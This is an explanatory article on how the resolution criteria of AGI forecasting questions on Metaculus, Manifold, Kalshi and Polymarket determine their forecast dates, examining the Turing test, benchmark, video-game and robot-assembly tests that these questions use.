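# How the resolution criteria of AGI forecasting questions shape their dates

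## What an AGI question on a forecasting platform consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for an AI system that could handle most of the intellectual work people do, as opposed to a system built for one task. Because the field has no agreed definition of AGI, two people could watch the same events and still disagree about whether it had arrived, which makes its arrival a bad thing to forecast directly. On forecasting platforms, which are websites that combine many predictions about a future event into a single figure, question writers therefore replace AGI with an event that can be checked, such as an AI system achieving a set of exam scores or the publication of a press release. Forecasters then predict when that event will happen. Journalists and researchers often quote the results as dates for AGI, but they are dates for these substitute events, which have little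 in common with one another.

### The four platforms

Metaculus users state probabilities rather than place bets, and the site awards them points once the outcome is clear. It uses a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a simple example of an improper rule, in which the score equals the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, a forecaster who believed an event was 80% likely would expect 0.68 points for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%.

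Manifold is a play-money prediction market. Users trade in mana, which Manifold says they cannot convert to cash. Anyone can open a market. The person who opens it usually settles it too, although the company has final authority, according to CryptoSlate's *Manifold Predictions Review*.

Polymarket and Kalshi, which The Information describes as the two biggest prediction markets, use real money. On both, a winning share pays $1 and a losing one pays nothing, so a share that trades at 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%.

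### The parts of a question

A question has a title, resolution criteria (the written conditions for settling it), and often fine print. It also has a resolver, who decides whether the conditions have been met, and a closing date, after which forecasting stops.

A question's title describes it, but the rules determine the result, as Polymarket tells traders. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, question writers should at least avoid titles that give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve. One of the best-known AGI questions was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* on Metaculus, and its criteria consisted of four tests that a typical college-educated person could easily complete. Metaculus now lists it under a title about the first "weakly general" AI system, which fits the criteria much better.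 It is question 3479 on the site, called "the weak question" here. The strong question, number 5121, concerns the first general AI system and includes a test with a robot.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. The background text on the question page doesn't affect how the question resolves, except in rare or older cases where the criteria cannot stand alone. The site also recommends what the political scientist Philip Tetlock calls the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could tell you definitively whether the event happened. "Will someone build AGI?" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know what you meant by AGI. Question writers solve this by listing specific tests, and a list that a system must pass in full is a test bundle. Both of the Metaculus questions just mentioned also contain a unified-system clause, which requires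 one integrated system to meet every test, rather than a collection of specialised programs behind one interface. In the early wording of the weak question, the system had to be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress during a video game.

Fine print covers the awkward cases, and sometimes it largely determines how a question resolves. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a cryptocurrency wallet's listing of a Kalshi series, requires the company to state explicitly that it has achieved AGI. Announcing an "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" system does not count. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, also a Kalshi series, shows a much simpler rule, under which OpenAI must announce by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and the question is resolved from OpenAI's statements. Kalshi puts a short version of the rules on the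 market page and the full text behind a link, so a trader who reads the rules may still miss part of them. Kalshi's *Rules Summary* includes a warning about this.

Who resolves a question depends on the platform. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve public questions. Kalshi resolves its own markets using the contract's rules and a source named in advance, according to its *Market Outcomes*. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome and back it with a deposit. If a dispute over the proposal escalates far enough, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome.

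Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set both the closing date and the scheduled resolution date to 1 January 2200. Neither date is a forecast of when such a system will arrive. Metaculus treats the scheduled resolution date as a non-binding guess, and a question of this kind closes early if the event comes first. The deadline matters far more on a real-money market because it is part of the claim, so a share in "before 2030" loses if the announcement comes in 2031.

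### How forecasts become a date

For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus takes the median of its users' standing forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. In the site's example, three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. If the forecaster at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. A community forecast can therefore move because the group of forecasters has changed, even if there is no news and nobody who remains has changed their mind.

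On a "when" question, each forecaster spreads their probability over a range of dates, and can put some of it beyond the end of the scale if the question allows that. Metaculus combines these forecasts. The community median is the date by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the question will have resolved, and the site shows it with the 25th and 75th percentiles in brackets. For example, a hypothetical entry of "2032 (2028–2045)" means a 25% chance that the question resolves before 2028, a 50% chance that it resolves before 2032, and a 25% chance that it resolves after 2045 or not at all.

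Other platforms show different statistics in the same place. Manifold's *AGI When?* has a separate price for each year, and its headline "expected" year is a mean, the sum of each year multiplied by its probability. In an undated comment, one trader pointed out that the headline stood at 2031 while the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 already came to 62%, which would put the median in 2029 or earlier. The two figures are consistent, because a small chance of a very late date moves the mean later by years but hardly changes the median. Traders also treat 2049, the last year on the scale, as "2049 or later", so the mean would be even later if the scale extended further.

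On Kalshi, the AGI series are ladders of yes-or-no contracts with successive deadlines, and the reader has to work out the median date from where the prices cross 50%. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) gives the prices for 28 March 2026, when traders put 48% on an official announcement by any company before 1 July 2028 and 56% on one before 1 January 2029. A straight line between the two crosses 50% in the middle of August 2028. But the contract for 1 April 2028 stood at 51% on the same day, which is inconsistent with the lower price for July, because any announcement made before April is also made before July. The most likely explanation is thin trading. The inconsistency means that this ladder fixes the median only to within some months. If no contract on a ladder reaches 50%, the prices show only that the median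 falls after the last deadline.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

"When AGI arrives" can refer to three different days, even after everyone has agreed on the criteria:

- the capability date, when a system exists that could meet the criteria, whether or not anyone has checked;
- the publication date, when someone has run a qualifying test and made the result public;
- the resolution date, when the resolver settles the question.

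Questions differ in which of these they track. *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine while it and human participants both try to pass as human. This is a capability date, so in principle nobody has to hold the test. The weak question, in its early wording, resolves to the first day on which a talk, press release, paper or other public report describes the system and its capabilities. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* likewise depends on a credible published document. The announcement markets fit none of these very well, because a company might announce AGI years before it has a system that would pass anyone's tests, or have such a system and not call it AGI.

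The step from publication to resolution is usually short. Most Kalshi markets settle within a few hours of a known outcome, according to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*. An undisputed Polymarket proposal takes about two hours to resolve, and a disputed one takes four to six days. Metaculus can take longer, but the delay doesn't affect the answer to a "when" question, because forecasters predict the day the criteria were met, even if the administrators decide later.

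The step from capability to publication can take years, because somebody has to run the test. Metaculus won't run it, since its policy is to reject any question that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the effort, and a long Turing test with expert judges would take far longer. The weak question calls for a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, but *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* notes that nobody runs the contest any more. When a trader on *AGI When?* asked who was planning the tests, one user replied that probably nobody was. Another thought that Long Bets, a site for public wagers, seemed committed to a test in 2029, to settle a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

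Some criteria allow a question to resolve without a demonstration. The early wording of the weak question accepts a "confident credible statement by its developers" instead. This could shorten the delay considerably if a developer is willing to make such a statement about a list of tests from 2020.

### The arithmetic of bundles and delays

For a question with several tests, all this comes down to one line:

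**resolution date = latest of the component dates + resolution lag**

A component date is the first day on which a system could meet one of the tests. The bundle requires all the tests to be met, so the latest component date is the one that counts, and the binding criterion is the test that forecasters expect to be met last. If the question has a unified-system clause, the latest component date is only the earliest day the full criteria could be met, since the first system to master the video game may fail the exam. The resolution lag is the time between a system becoming able to meet the criteria and the question being resolved. On Metaculus, the part of the lag that matters to forecasters ends with publication.

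Two illustrations show how much these terms can matter. The inputs are invented, and neither illustration is an estimate of anything.

Suppose a question bundles four tests, each with an 80% chance of being met by a given year. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all are met or none are, the chance is 80%. The same estimates for the separate tests therefore put the community median after that year if the tests are independent and before it if they are perfectly correlated. Independent tests would each need a chance of about 84% for the bundle to reach 50%. Real tests of AI presumably fall in between, because general progress helps with all of them but each has its own obstacles.

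Correlation between the tests matters much less when one test is far harder than the rest. With three tests at 99% and one at 50%, the chance of passing all four is about 49% if the tests are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. A forecaster can then mostly ignore the easy tests and study the hard one.

Now suppose that a capable system already exists, and that in any year there is a 25% chance that someone stages the qualifying trial. The chance that nobody has done so after *t* years is 0.75 to the power *t*, which falls to one half at about 2.4 years. That is the median wait, and it comes on top of however long the capability took. At 10% a year the median wait would be about 6.6 years. Even at 25%, there is a chance of roughly 6% that no trial has taken place after a decade. (This assumes that the trial, once held, goes the machine's way and that publication is immediate.)

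The formula applies to any single course of events, but medians can't simply be added this way. Two independent waits in a row, each with a median of 2.4 years and the same constant chance of ending at any given time, have a combined median of about 5.8 years, not 4.8. So a reader who adds a typical delay to someone's median date for the capability will tend to get a date that is too early.

### The questions side by side

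The main questions are outlined below. Some appear on more than one platform. For instance, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the strong question and resolves on the same criteria. *AGI When?* is the only question that is just about when a capability is reached, and three of the seven depend entirely on what a company chooses to announce.

| Question | Platform | What must happen | Who decides |
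|---|---|---|---|
| Weak question (3479) | Metaculus | One system passes a Loebner-type Turing test, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns (the Winograd schema), the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam) and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Metaculus administrators; in the early wording, the question's author and two AI experts if the result was contested |
| Strong question (5121) | Metaculus, with a copy on Manifold | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a robot test with a model car, a question-answering test and a programming test | Metaculus administrators |
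| Long, informed, adversarial Turing test | Metaculus | A credible document reports that an AI has passed such a test | Metaculus administrators |
| *AGI When?* | Manifold | A system exists that could pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test | The market's creator, with the last word to Manifold |
| Any company achieves AGI | Kalshi | A company states officially and explicitly, before the deadline, that it has achieved AGI | Kalshi |
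| OpenAI achieves AGI | Kalshi | OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI | Kalshi, from what OpenAI has said |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket | OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has developed AGI | Whoever proposes an outcome, if nobody disputes it; in the last resort, a vote of UMA token holders |

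## Metaculus's question on "weakly general" AI

The weak question was still open on 26 October 2026, when the community median was 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029, from about 1,800 forecasters. The lower quartile had already passed. Some forecasters may think that a qualifying system is already public and that only the ruling is still to come, and others may not have updated their forecasts in a while.

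It is odd that the question is still open. Its text describes the four tests as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human", and the AI systems of 2026 can do many things that a typical graduate can't. The question remains open mostly because each test has conditions attached, and somebody has to make the effort to meet them.

### How the text has changed

Anthony opened the question on 18 January 2020. By January 2023, when a futurist website reposted it, the "weakly general" title had replaced the original one. The early text defined "an artificial general intelligence" as a single system that could meet the four tests. Later quotations define an "AI system" instead, but still include the four tests.

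Links to the question have contained the old title, the phrase "AGI arrival" and a shorter title, "date weakly general AI is publicly known", so readers can't use the web address to tell the versions apart.

A change to the SAT test matters more, because the original wording could disqualify almost any modern language model (a system that learns to produce text from huge amounts of it). The early text required a system to have "less than ten SAT exams" in its training data, though it could train on other mathematics problems if they were arguably distinct from SAT exams. Some quotations that already use the term "AI system" still contain this limit, but at least one other stops after the requirement to work from images of the pages. Metaculus most likely renamed the question first and dropped the limit later. The date is unclear from the quotations, and whoever copied the shorter text may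 have cut the limit themselves. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular model qualifies should check the question page for this limit.

### The Turing test

The weak question requires a system to "reliably" pass a Turing test "of the type" for which the Loebner contest offered its silver prize, for conversation by text alone. The contest also offered a $100,000 gold prize for a program that could handle pictures and sound as well.

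The contest's rules changed so much over the years that "of the type" could describe very different tests. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* describes the first contest, in which ten judges scored ten conversation partners, six of them programs. The prize committee chose judges with "no special expertise in computer science" from people who had answered a newspaper advertisement for a job that required little more than typing ability. The committee also changed the test's structure and scoring because it thought no program had any chance of passing Turing's original version. A system that can fool judges like these on a restricted topic might not fool an expert who can ask anything.

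By 2018 the finals were much harder. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes four rounds with four judges, four programs and four humans. In each round, each judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes. A program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post notes that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance.

If a program were impossible to tell from a human, each judge would be guessing and would take the program for the human half the time. Assuming the judges decide independently, the program would fool at least two of the four in 11 cases out of 16, or about 69%, and so would miss the prize in nearly a third of contests. On the same assumption, a much weaker program that fools each judge only a quarter of the time would still win about 26% of contests. The word "reliably" presumably rules out a lucky win, but it can't mean winning every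 time. Neither the contest's format nor the question's text specifies a number of trials that would distinguish the two programs.

Metaculus's administrators settled one part of this in a comment. They noted that judges in past contests had given the chatbots Winograd schemas, the puzzles that make up another of the four tests. They took this as evidence that the criterion means an adversarial test with "reasonably well informed judges" rather than people with little or no knowledge of the field. That reading excludes the first contest's format and fits the later one.

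On this reading, the Turing test is arguably the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. A judge who finds a weak point can spend the rest of the conversation on it, whereas an exam has the same questions for everyone. One commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible*, a discussion from the time of OpenAI's GPT-4, pointed out that GPT-4 played most board games badly and that a judge could start a board game over text.

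A program can also give itself away by looking too capable. Steve Worswick, who created Mitsuku, the chatbot that won the bronze prize in 2018, said that a person asked for the population of Norway wouldn't reply with the exact figure. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, from May 2023, treats this as a fairly minor obstacle that further training or careful instructions could remove. It puts much more weight on how quickly people caught the chatbots of the time. An unpractised judge could typically do so within two minutes, unless the human was pretending to be a machine. The community's lower quartile for the weak question was then July 2024. The paper describes resolution by that date as hard to imagine, and the question did not resolve by then.

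The best result since then comes from much shorter conversations. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported in 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests, in which they talked to a person and the model at the same time. The researchers had instructed the model to play a particular kind of person. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. This supports the guess that careful instructions can hide a model's excess ability, and it is a far better performance than Mitsuku's. But the judges were students and online workers with five minutes each, where the administrators' reading calls for informed judges and the finals gave them 25. So a general system has passed a Turing test, and it isn't the one in the question. (Other Metaculus questions require conversations of several hours.)

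The Loebner Prize contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. In September 2021 someone nevertheless opened the Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), which drew five forecasters and had a median forecast of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 27 October 2021, about a month after it opened. The weak question avoided this outcome because it requires a test of the same type rather than the medal itself.

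Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had many more forecasters, 791 in total. In December 2024 it was closed to new forecasts and awaiting resolution, with a community forecast of 60% and quartiles of 40% and 75%. The 60% is what forecasters expected before the question closed, so it shouldn't count as evidence that a system has passed.

### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve without noticing. In "The jug wouldn't fit on the shelf because it was too wide," "it" refers to the jug. If "wide" is replaced with "narrow," "it" refers to the shelf, although the grammar is the same. The reader has to know something about jugs and shelves to tell which is meant, so researchers once hoped these puzzles would expose programs with no understanding of the world.

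The hope faded when it turned out that language models could exploit word associations in many of the sentences. Winogrande, a much larger set from 2019, leaves out problems that can be solved this way. The weak question requires a score of 90% on Winogrande or on a comparable set where humans score at least 90%. Each problem has two possible answers, so guessing gets about 50%.

OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande after seeing five worked examples, just short of the threshold. Specialised models had already passed 90% after researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further) on Winogrande's own practice problems. Few people would doubt that the leading models of 2026 could pass 90% too, but developers seldom publish Winogrande scores any more. A general system has therefore very probably met this test without anyone publishing the evidence a resolver would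 want.

### The SAT

To meet the SAT criterion, a system must take the mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages, and reach the 75th percentile of that year's students. In 2016, that was a score of 600 out of a maximum of 800. Three quarters of students don't reach the 75th percentile, so it's debatable whether a typical graduate would find this criterion easy.

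In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 on the SAT's math section, at the 89th percentile. OpenAI supplied images only for the questions that needed them, so the model wasn't working from images alone. This hardly matters today, since later models routinely read photographed text and can solve problems far harder than those on a school exam. In July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

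The limit on past papers is a bigger obstacle, if it still applies. Old SAT exams are all over the internet, so a developer that trains a model on a large part of the web would struggle to show that the training data included fewer than ten of them. Under the early wording, a model could solve every problem on the exam and still fail the criterion because of its training data. Someone could train a model from scratch on filtered data just to comply, but that would be enormously expensive. Without the limit, the SAT test is surely the easiest of the four.

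### Montezuma's Revenge

A system must learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game from 1984, from "just visual inputs and standard controls" and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play. The player controls an explorer who jumps and climbs ladders to get past enemies and traps in an underground maze.

*Montezuma's Revenge* became famous in AI research because programs that learn by trial and error, repeating whatever raises their score, failed at it. The score stays at zero until the player has made a long series of correct moves, and one mistake along the way is usually fatal, so a program that starts with random moves may never earn any points to learn from.

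*Atari early* covers Agent57, a specialised program from the Google laboratory DeepMind that in 2020 beat a human baseline on all 57 Atari games in a standard set, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agent57 could only play Atari games, and beating a baseline score isn't the same as visiting every room. DeepMind later put its training at nearly 80 billion frames, which at 60 frames a second is more than 40 years of continuous play. The weak question allows 100 hours, or 21.6 million frames, roughly 3,700 times less.

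Progress on the game then more or less stopped. Metaculus' *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge* concerned the best score by a program without built-in knowledge of the game. It resolved at 43,800 points for January 2022, while the forecasters' median had been about 81,000. They did far worse on the same record a year later. In Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), the median for February 2023 was 1.08 million points, but the answer was 43,791, so the record hadn't moved. The forecasters seem to have assumed that researchers would keep working on the game. A very hard problem would also produce a flat record, but the scores had been rising until then, so it is more likely that most people lost interest.

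The criteria refer readers to an older "closely-related question" that had a similar problem, Metaculus's *When will an AI achieve competency in the Atari classic Montezuma's Revenge?* (2017). It closed in August 2018 with an estimate of June 2019 and was still unresolved in November 2025.

### General models that play games

A general model would have to play the game without years of practice, and until recently none could. The undated post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* reports a test of Operator, OpenAI's first agent for using a computer. The test used a purpose-built, simplified platform game, similar in abstract complexity to the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* and adapted to Operator's poor vision. Operator worked out the hazards and a grappling tool, but got stuck on a ladder because it couldn't see that it was climbing. It finished after the tester told it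 to keep pressing "up".

The post concludes that Operator met the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion in spirit, which is too generous, because Operator needed a custom game and a human adviser. The author concedes that the visuals and movement of the real game were far beyond Operator's abilities. The post also treats the other three tests as met long ago, but it describes the Turing test as two hours long, which is a condition from the strong question.

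The results from September and October 2026 are much better, but none is for *Montezuma's Revenge*, and each departs from the required conditions in a different way.

- Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* covers an enthusiast's experiment with *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, finished it in September for $571 worth of computing. It received screenshots, but also data on its character's position, and the game stood still while the model was thinking. The enthusiast, known as CozyBlaze, cautioned that the run wasn't a benchmark.
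- The same model won *NetHack*, a notoriously unforgiving dungeon game, on 21 September, as Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, describes. It succeeded on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. *NetHack* takes turns and runs in a text terminal, so the model needed neither eyesight nor reflexes, and it could consult the game's source code.
- Four agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon defeated the final boss of *Minecraft* in just over a day, for about $520, according to Hawking (2026), in *Four AI Agents Have Slain Minecraft's Ender Dragon*. They wrote 2,783 JavaScript programs along the way, which is some distance from "standard controls".

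The evidence on learning is even stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments whose rules a system has to discover for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software around it and 99.9% with software that lets it keep its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The *Montezuma's Revenge* test was supposed to measure whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game from little experience. An inability to do this is probably not what stops GPT-6 Astra from resolving the weak question.

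The system must still play the actual game by sight, with accurate jumps. When GPT-4 was new, the software designer Andy Matuschak wrote in his notes that he thought a specially fine-tuned version could pass the other three tests, but that GPT-4 responded too slowly to play in real time. However, the criterion is the *equivalent* of less than 100 hours of real-time play, which seems to limit how much of the game the system experiences. If so, the game could be paused between moves to give a slow model time to respond. The *Portal* video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out.

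The text of the *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion also doesn't exclude prior reading about the game, since it has no limit on training data like the one in the SAT criterion. A language model has presumably seen maps and walkthroughs of such a well-known game. A strict resolver could object that such a model didn't "learn" the game by playing it, and it isn't clear whether that objection would be right.

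### Meeting the tests together

The unified-system clause requires one system to do all this. That was a serious obstacle in 2020, when the best Atari-playing system couldn't read a sentence and the best language models couldn't process images. A trader on *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that refers to the Metaculus question, was still betting on NO because of the clause and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The clause excludes much less now that ordinary commercial models take in text and images and operate software. It is less clear how it applies to models that write their own tools. GPT-6 Astra programmed the software through which it played *NetHack*, including helper programs for the tedious parts. A model plus its helpers could count as a single system or as a collection of sub-systems that the model has cobbled together, and the clause was written before this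 question arose.

Some critics think the clause excludes too little, because it allows a developer to train a system for exactly these tests. A developer could fine-tune an existing language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be one neural network, with no separate part for the game, and it could explain its answers and describe its progress as the clause requires. It might also be useless at anything else, since further training on one task often makes a model worse at unrelated ones. On this view, the question could resolve on a system that is not even weakly general.

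Defenders of the question reply that the tests differ so much that any single system able to pass them all would be good at much else too. They also read "unified" as excluding a system trained only for the tests. That may well have been roughly the clause's purpose, since it ends with "a single system applicable to many problems". But the clause has no rule about training, and the critics are right that two forecasters who read it differently are forecasting different events.

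The objection is convincing for three of the four tests but much weaker for the Turing test, at least as the administrators read it. Training can teach a model to make typing errors and to forget the population of Norway, but no narrow set of examples covers everything an informed judge might bring up in 25 minutes. If the judges were recruited through a newspaper advertisement, a model fine-tuned to fool them in conversation might pass. So whether the question measures general ability depends largely on how good the judges are, which is addressed only in a comment and not in the criteria.

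This also bears on which test is the binding criterion, the last one to be met. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* puts *Montezuma's Revenge* last, while *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* puts the Turing test last. The game was a reasonable choice when general models could barely climb a ladder in it. After the results of autumn 2026, the Turing test seems the better answer, partly because it is hard to pass and partly because it is difficult to arrange.

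A hobbyist can now run a leading model through a long video game for the price of a cheap laptop, so someone may meet the *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement for fun. Laboratories don't need to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on a single Atari game, and they have no commercial reason to. A Loebner-style final needs informed judges, human participants who are trying to seem human, and enough rounds to tell skill from luck, and the people who used to organise one have stopped. A commenter on *Is weakly general AI already possible* argued in the GPT-4 era that if OpenAI could already build such a system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when it would be worth anyone's while.

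The early wording does allow a system's developers to make a "confident credible statement" that it meets the criteria instead of demonstrating it. They could make that statement about the SAT and Winograd schemas after an afternoon's work, and about *Montezuma's Revenge* after a few days. For the Turing test, probably only the results of a Turing test would make the statement credible.

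## Metaculus's question on the first general AI system, and its robot test

The strong question's date is about three years later than the weak one's. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a community median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036, from about 1,900 forecasters. Two of the strong question's four tests are written benchmarks. AI systems have passed one of them and could very probably pass the other. The remaining two tests are a long Turing test and one in which a robot must assemble a model racing car.

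### What the text requires

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, wrote the question, and Metaculus opened it on 23 August 2020. Most of the current criteria must have been added later, because the two benchmarks came out in September 2020 and May 2021, and the car is a "circa-2021" kit. Forecasts from the question's first weeks were therefore made under different criteria.

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of the wording from 15 March 2026, and Manifold has an older copy on its mirror of the question. Between them they give these four tests:

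- The system must "reliably" pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files. A single demonstration is enough, if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed.
- It must have "general robotic capabilities", of the type needed to assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions. Again, one demonstration is enough.
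- It must average at least 90% across all the tasks in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. The older copy also requires at least 75% in every single task, and many descriptions of the question still include this minimum.
- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming problems by Hendrycks, Steven Basart and others. Only the system's first answer to each problem counts.

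The standard for all four is that they are "completable by at least some humans". This is much more demanding than the weak question's standard of a typical graduate, though the phrase doesn't require the same human to complete all four.

The unified-system clause nearly matches the one in the weak question, except that its examples include naming objects and reporting progress while the system builds the model. In the older copy, the question can resolve through a demonstration of all four tests, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses.

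### The two benchmarks

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, using strong candidates' results on the real exams where available. The 90% threshold is slightly above this estimate, which represents a large team of specialists each answering only the questions in their own field. Probably no single person could reach it, so it fits poorly with the idea of a test that some humans can complete.

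In December 2023, Google reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra. The model worked through each question up to 32 times and gave the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. With the usual method it scored 83.7%. Unlike the APPS criterion, the MMLU criterion doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the 90.0% score arguably met it. In September 2024, OpenAI reported about 92% for its o1 model with one attempt per question, so the criterion as currently worded has been met.

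The old minimum of 75% in every task was hard to check, because developers usually publish only the average, and hard to meet, because part of the answer key is wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) checked a sample of the exam's questions and found errors in 57% of those on virology, so a system that answered every virology question correctly might well have failed the criterion. This may be why Metaculus dropped the minimum, although the copies of the question's text don't include a reason. The paper estimates an error rate of about 6.5% for the whole exam. A system that disagreed with the key on every faulty question could therefore score at most about 93.5%, only 3.5 points above a threshold of 90%.

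Metaculus's separate question about the same exam, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), was still open in November 2025, nearly two years after Google's announcement. Its median forecast was 5 January 2026. Either a more detailed condition in the criteria was still unmet, or nobody had given the administrators the evidence they needed.

There is less direct evidence on APPS. When it came out, the best model solved fewer than 1% of the interview-level problems. A solution has to pass all of a problem's automatic checks, so a program that fails one gets no credit. The leading laboratories soon moved on to other programming tests and don't usually report APPS scores for their new models. But in September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the problems are far harder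 than interview questions. If a current model scored below 90% on APPS, the cause would probably be faulty checks or garbled problem statements.

Laboratories tend to drop a benchmark once their models all score near the top, because it no longer shows which is better, so their silence about MMLU suggests that it has become too easy. The missing scores are inconvenient for a resolver, who can't use older models' results because the same system must pass all the tests. But the questions in both benchmarks are public, and anyone with access to a model can run them in a day or so. They have also been on the internet for years, so models have presumably seen many of the answers, which the criteria don't forbid. A high score is now weak evidence of general ability, and neither benchmark is likely to delay the question's resolution.

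### What building the car involves

The Ferrari 312 T4 was a 1979 Formula One car, and a 1:8 model of it is a little over half a metre long. The question links to an archived page of assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells model kits in instalments. Kits of this type usually have hundreds of metal and plastic parts, most of them held together by small screws, and usually take a hobbyist tens of hours to build.

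Most of the steps are easy for a person. The builder finds the right part among several similar ones, works out from a picture which way round it goes, and holds it in place while turning a screw a few millimetres long. The screw can damage the thread if it goes in at an angle, or crack the plastic if it's too tight. Tyres and hoses bend when pushed. Some mistakes show up only much later, for example when a panel won't close over an engine part that went in backwards, and the builder has to take the model apart to fix them.

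The criteria make the robot test easier in several ways. The system only has to do this "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so its developers can choose the arms, grippers and powered screwdrivers. The criteria set no limit on time or failed attempts. They also don't define "satisfactorily", so a model with a wobbly mirror would presumably pass.

The strong question is less clear about how much the system can practise on the kit beforehand. Its only rule on this is the phrase "general robotic capabilities", which should exclude a machine programmed to build one particular car. That exclusion matters because engineers have long been able to build such machines. In 2018 a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two industrial arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but the researchers had supplied the sequence of steps. A general system that had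 practised on a hundred examples of the Ferrari would be a harder case, and the administrators would have to decide it. Manifold's *Robot assembles IKEA furniture using printed instructions, before 2030?* explicitly allows a robot trained for the task, provided that any adult or ordinary business can order that model.

### How far robots have got

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, assessed what autonomous robots could do as of February 2026. It placed the assembly of IKEA furniture in the lowest of its five categories, "early research stage". Its version of the task is stricter than the Ferrari test in two respects. The robot can't have trained on the item it builds, and it must take no more than four times as long as an average person. In the closest attempt they found, a robot at Berkeley positioned one type of plank while a human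 did all the screwing.

They rated the insertion of small objects one category higher, at "significant limits in lab". Robots had put earphones into a charging case and turned a key in a lock, typically at a third to a fifth of human speed. There was no evidence that they could do the same with a different case or lock. One robot inserted four types of rigid connector, such as USB and HDMI plugs, with 100% success, but took 27 seconds for each.

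The best result on a full-size object came in July from *FurnitureVLA* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), in which two robot arms assembled an IKEA chair in seven stages. The researchers started from π0.5, a general robot policy by Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Without further training, π0.5 never completed any of three pieces of furniture in simulation. After training on 500 simulated demonstrations of each piece, it completed 48% of its attempts on average. The researchers then split each job into stages and trained the policy to estimate its progress, so that it would start the next stage at the right time. This raised the average to 80%, though the rate for the chair was only 56%.

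Using real robot arms, the policy completed the chair in 6 of 15 attempts (40%) after 100 demonstrations by a human operator. With so few attempts, the true rate could be from about 16% to 68%.

This is impressive, but the task was much easier than assembling the Ferrari. The researchers replaced the screws with magnets to avoid the harder problem of screwing, so a part could be a centimetre out of place and still snap on. Every part also started within 3 cm of its expected position, and the policy was trained on this exact chair, with a written instruction for each stage instead of a manual. In simulation, the whole job took about two and a half minutes.

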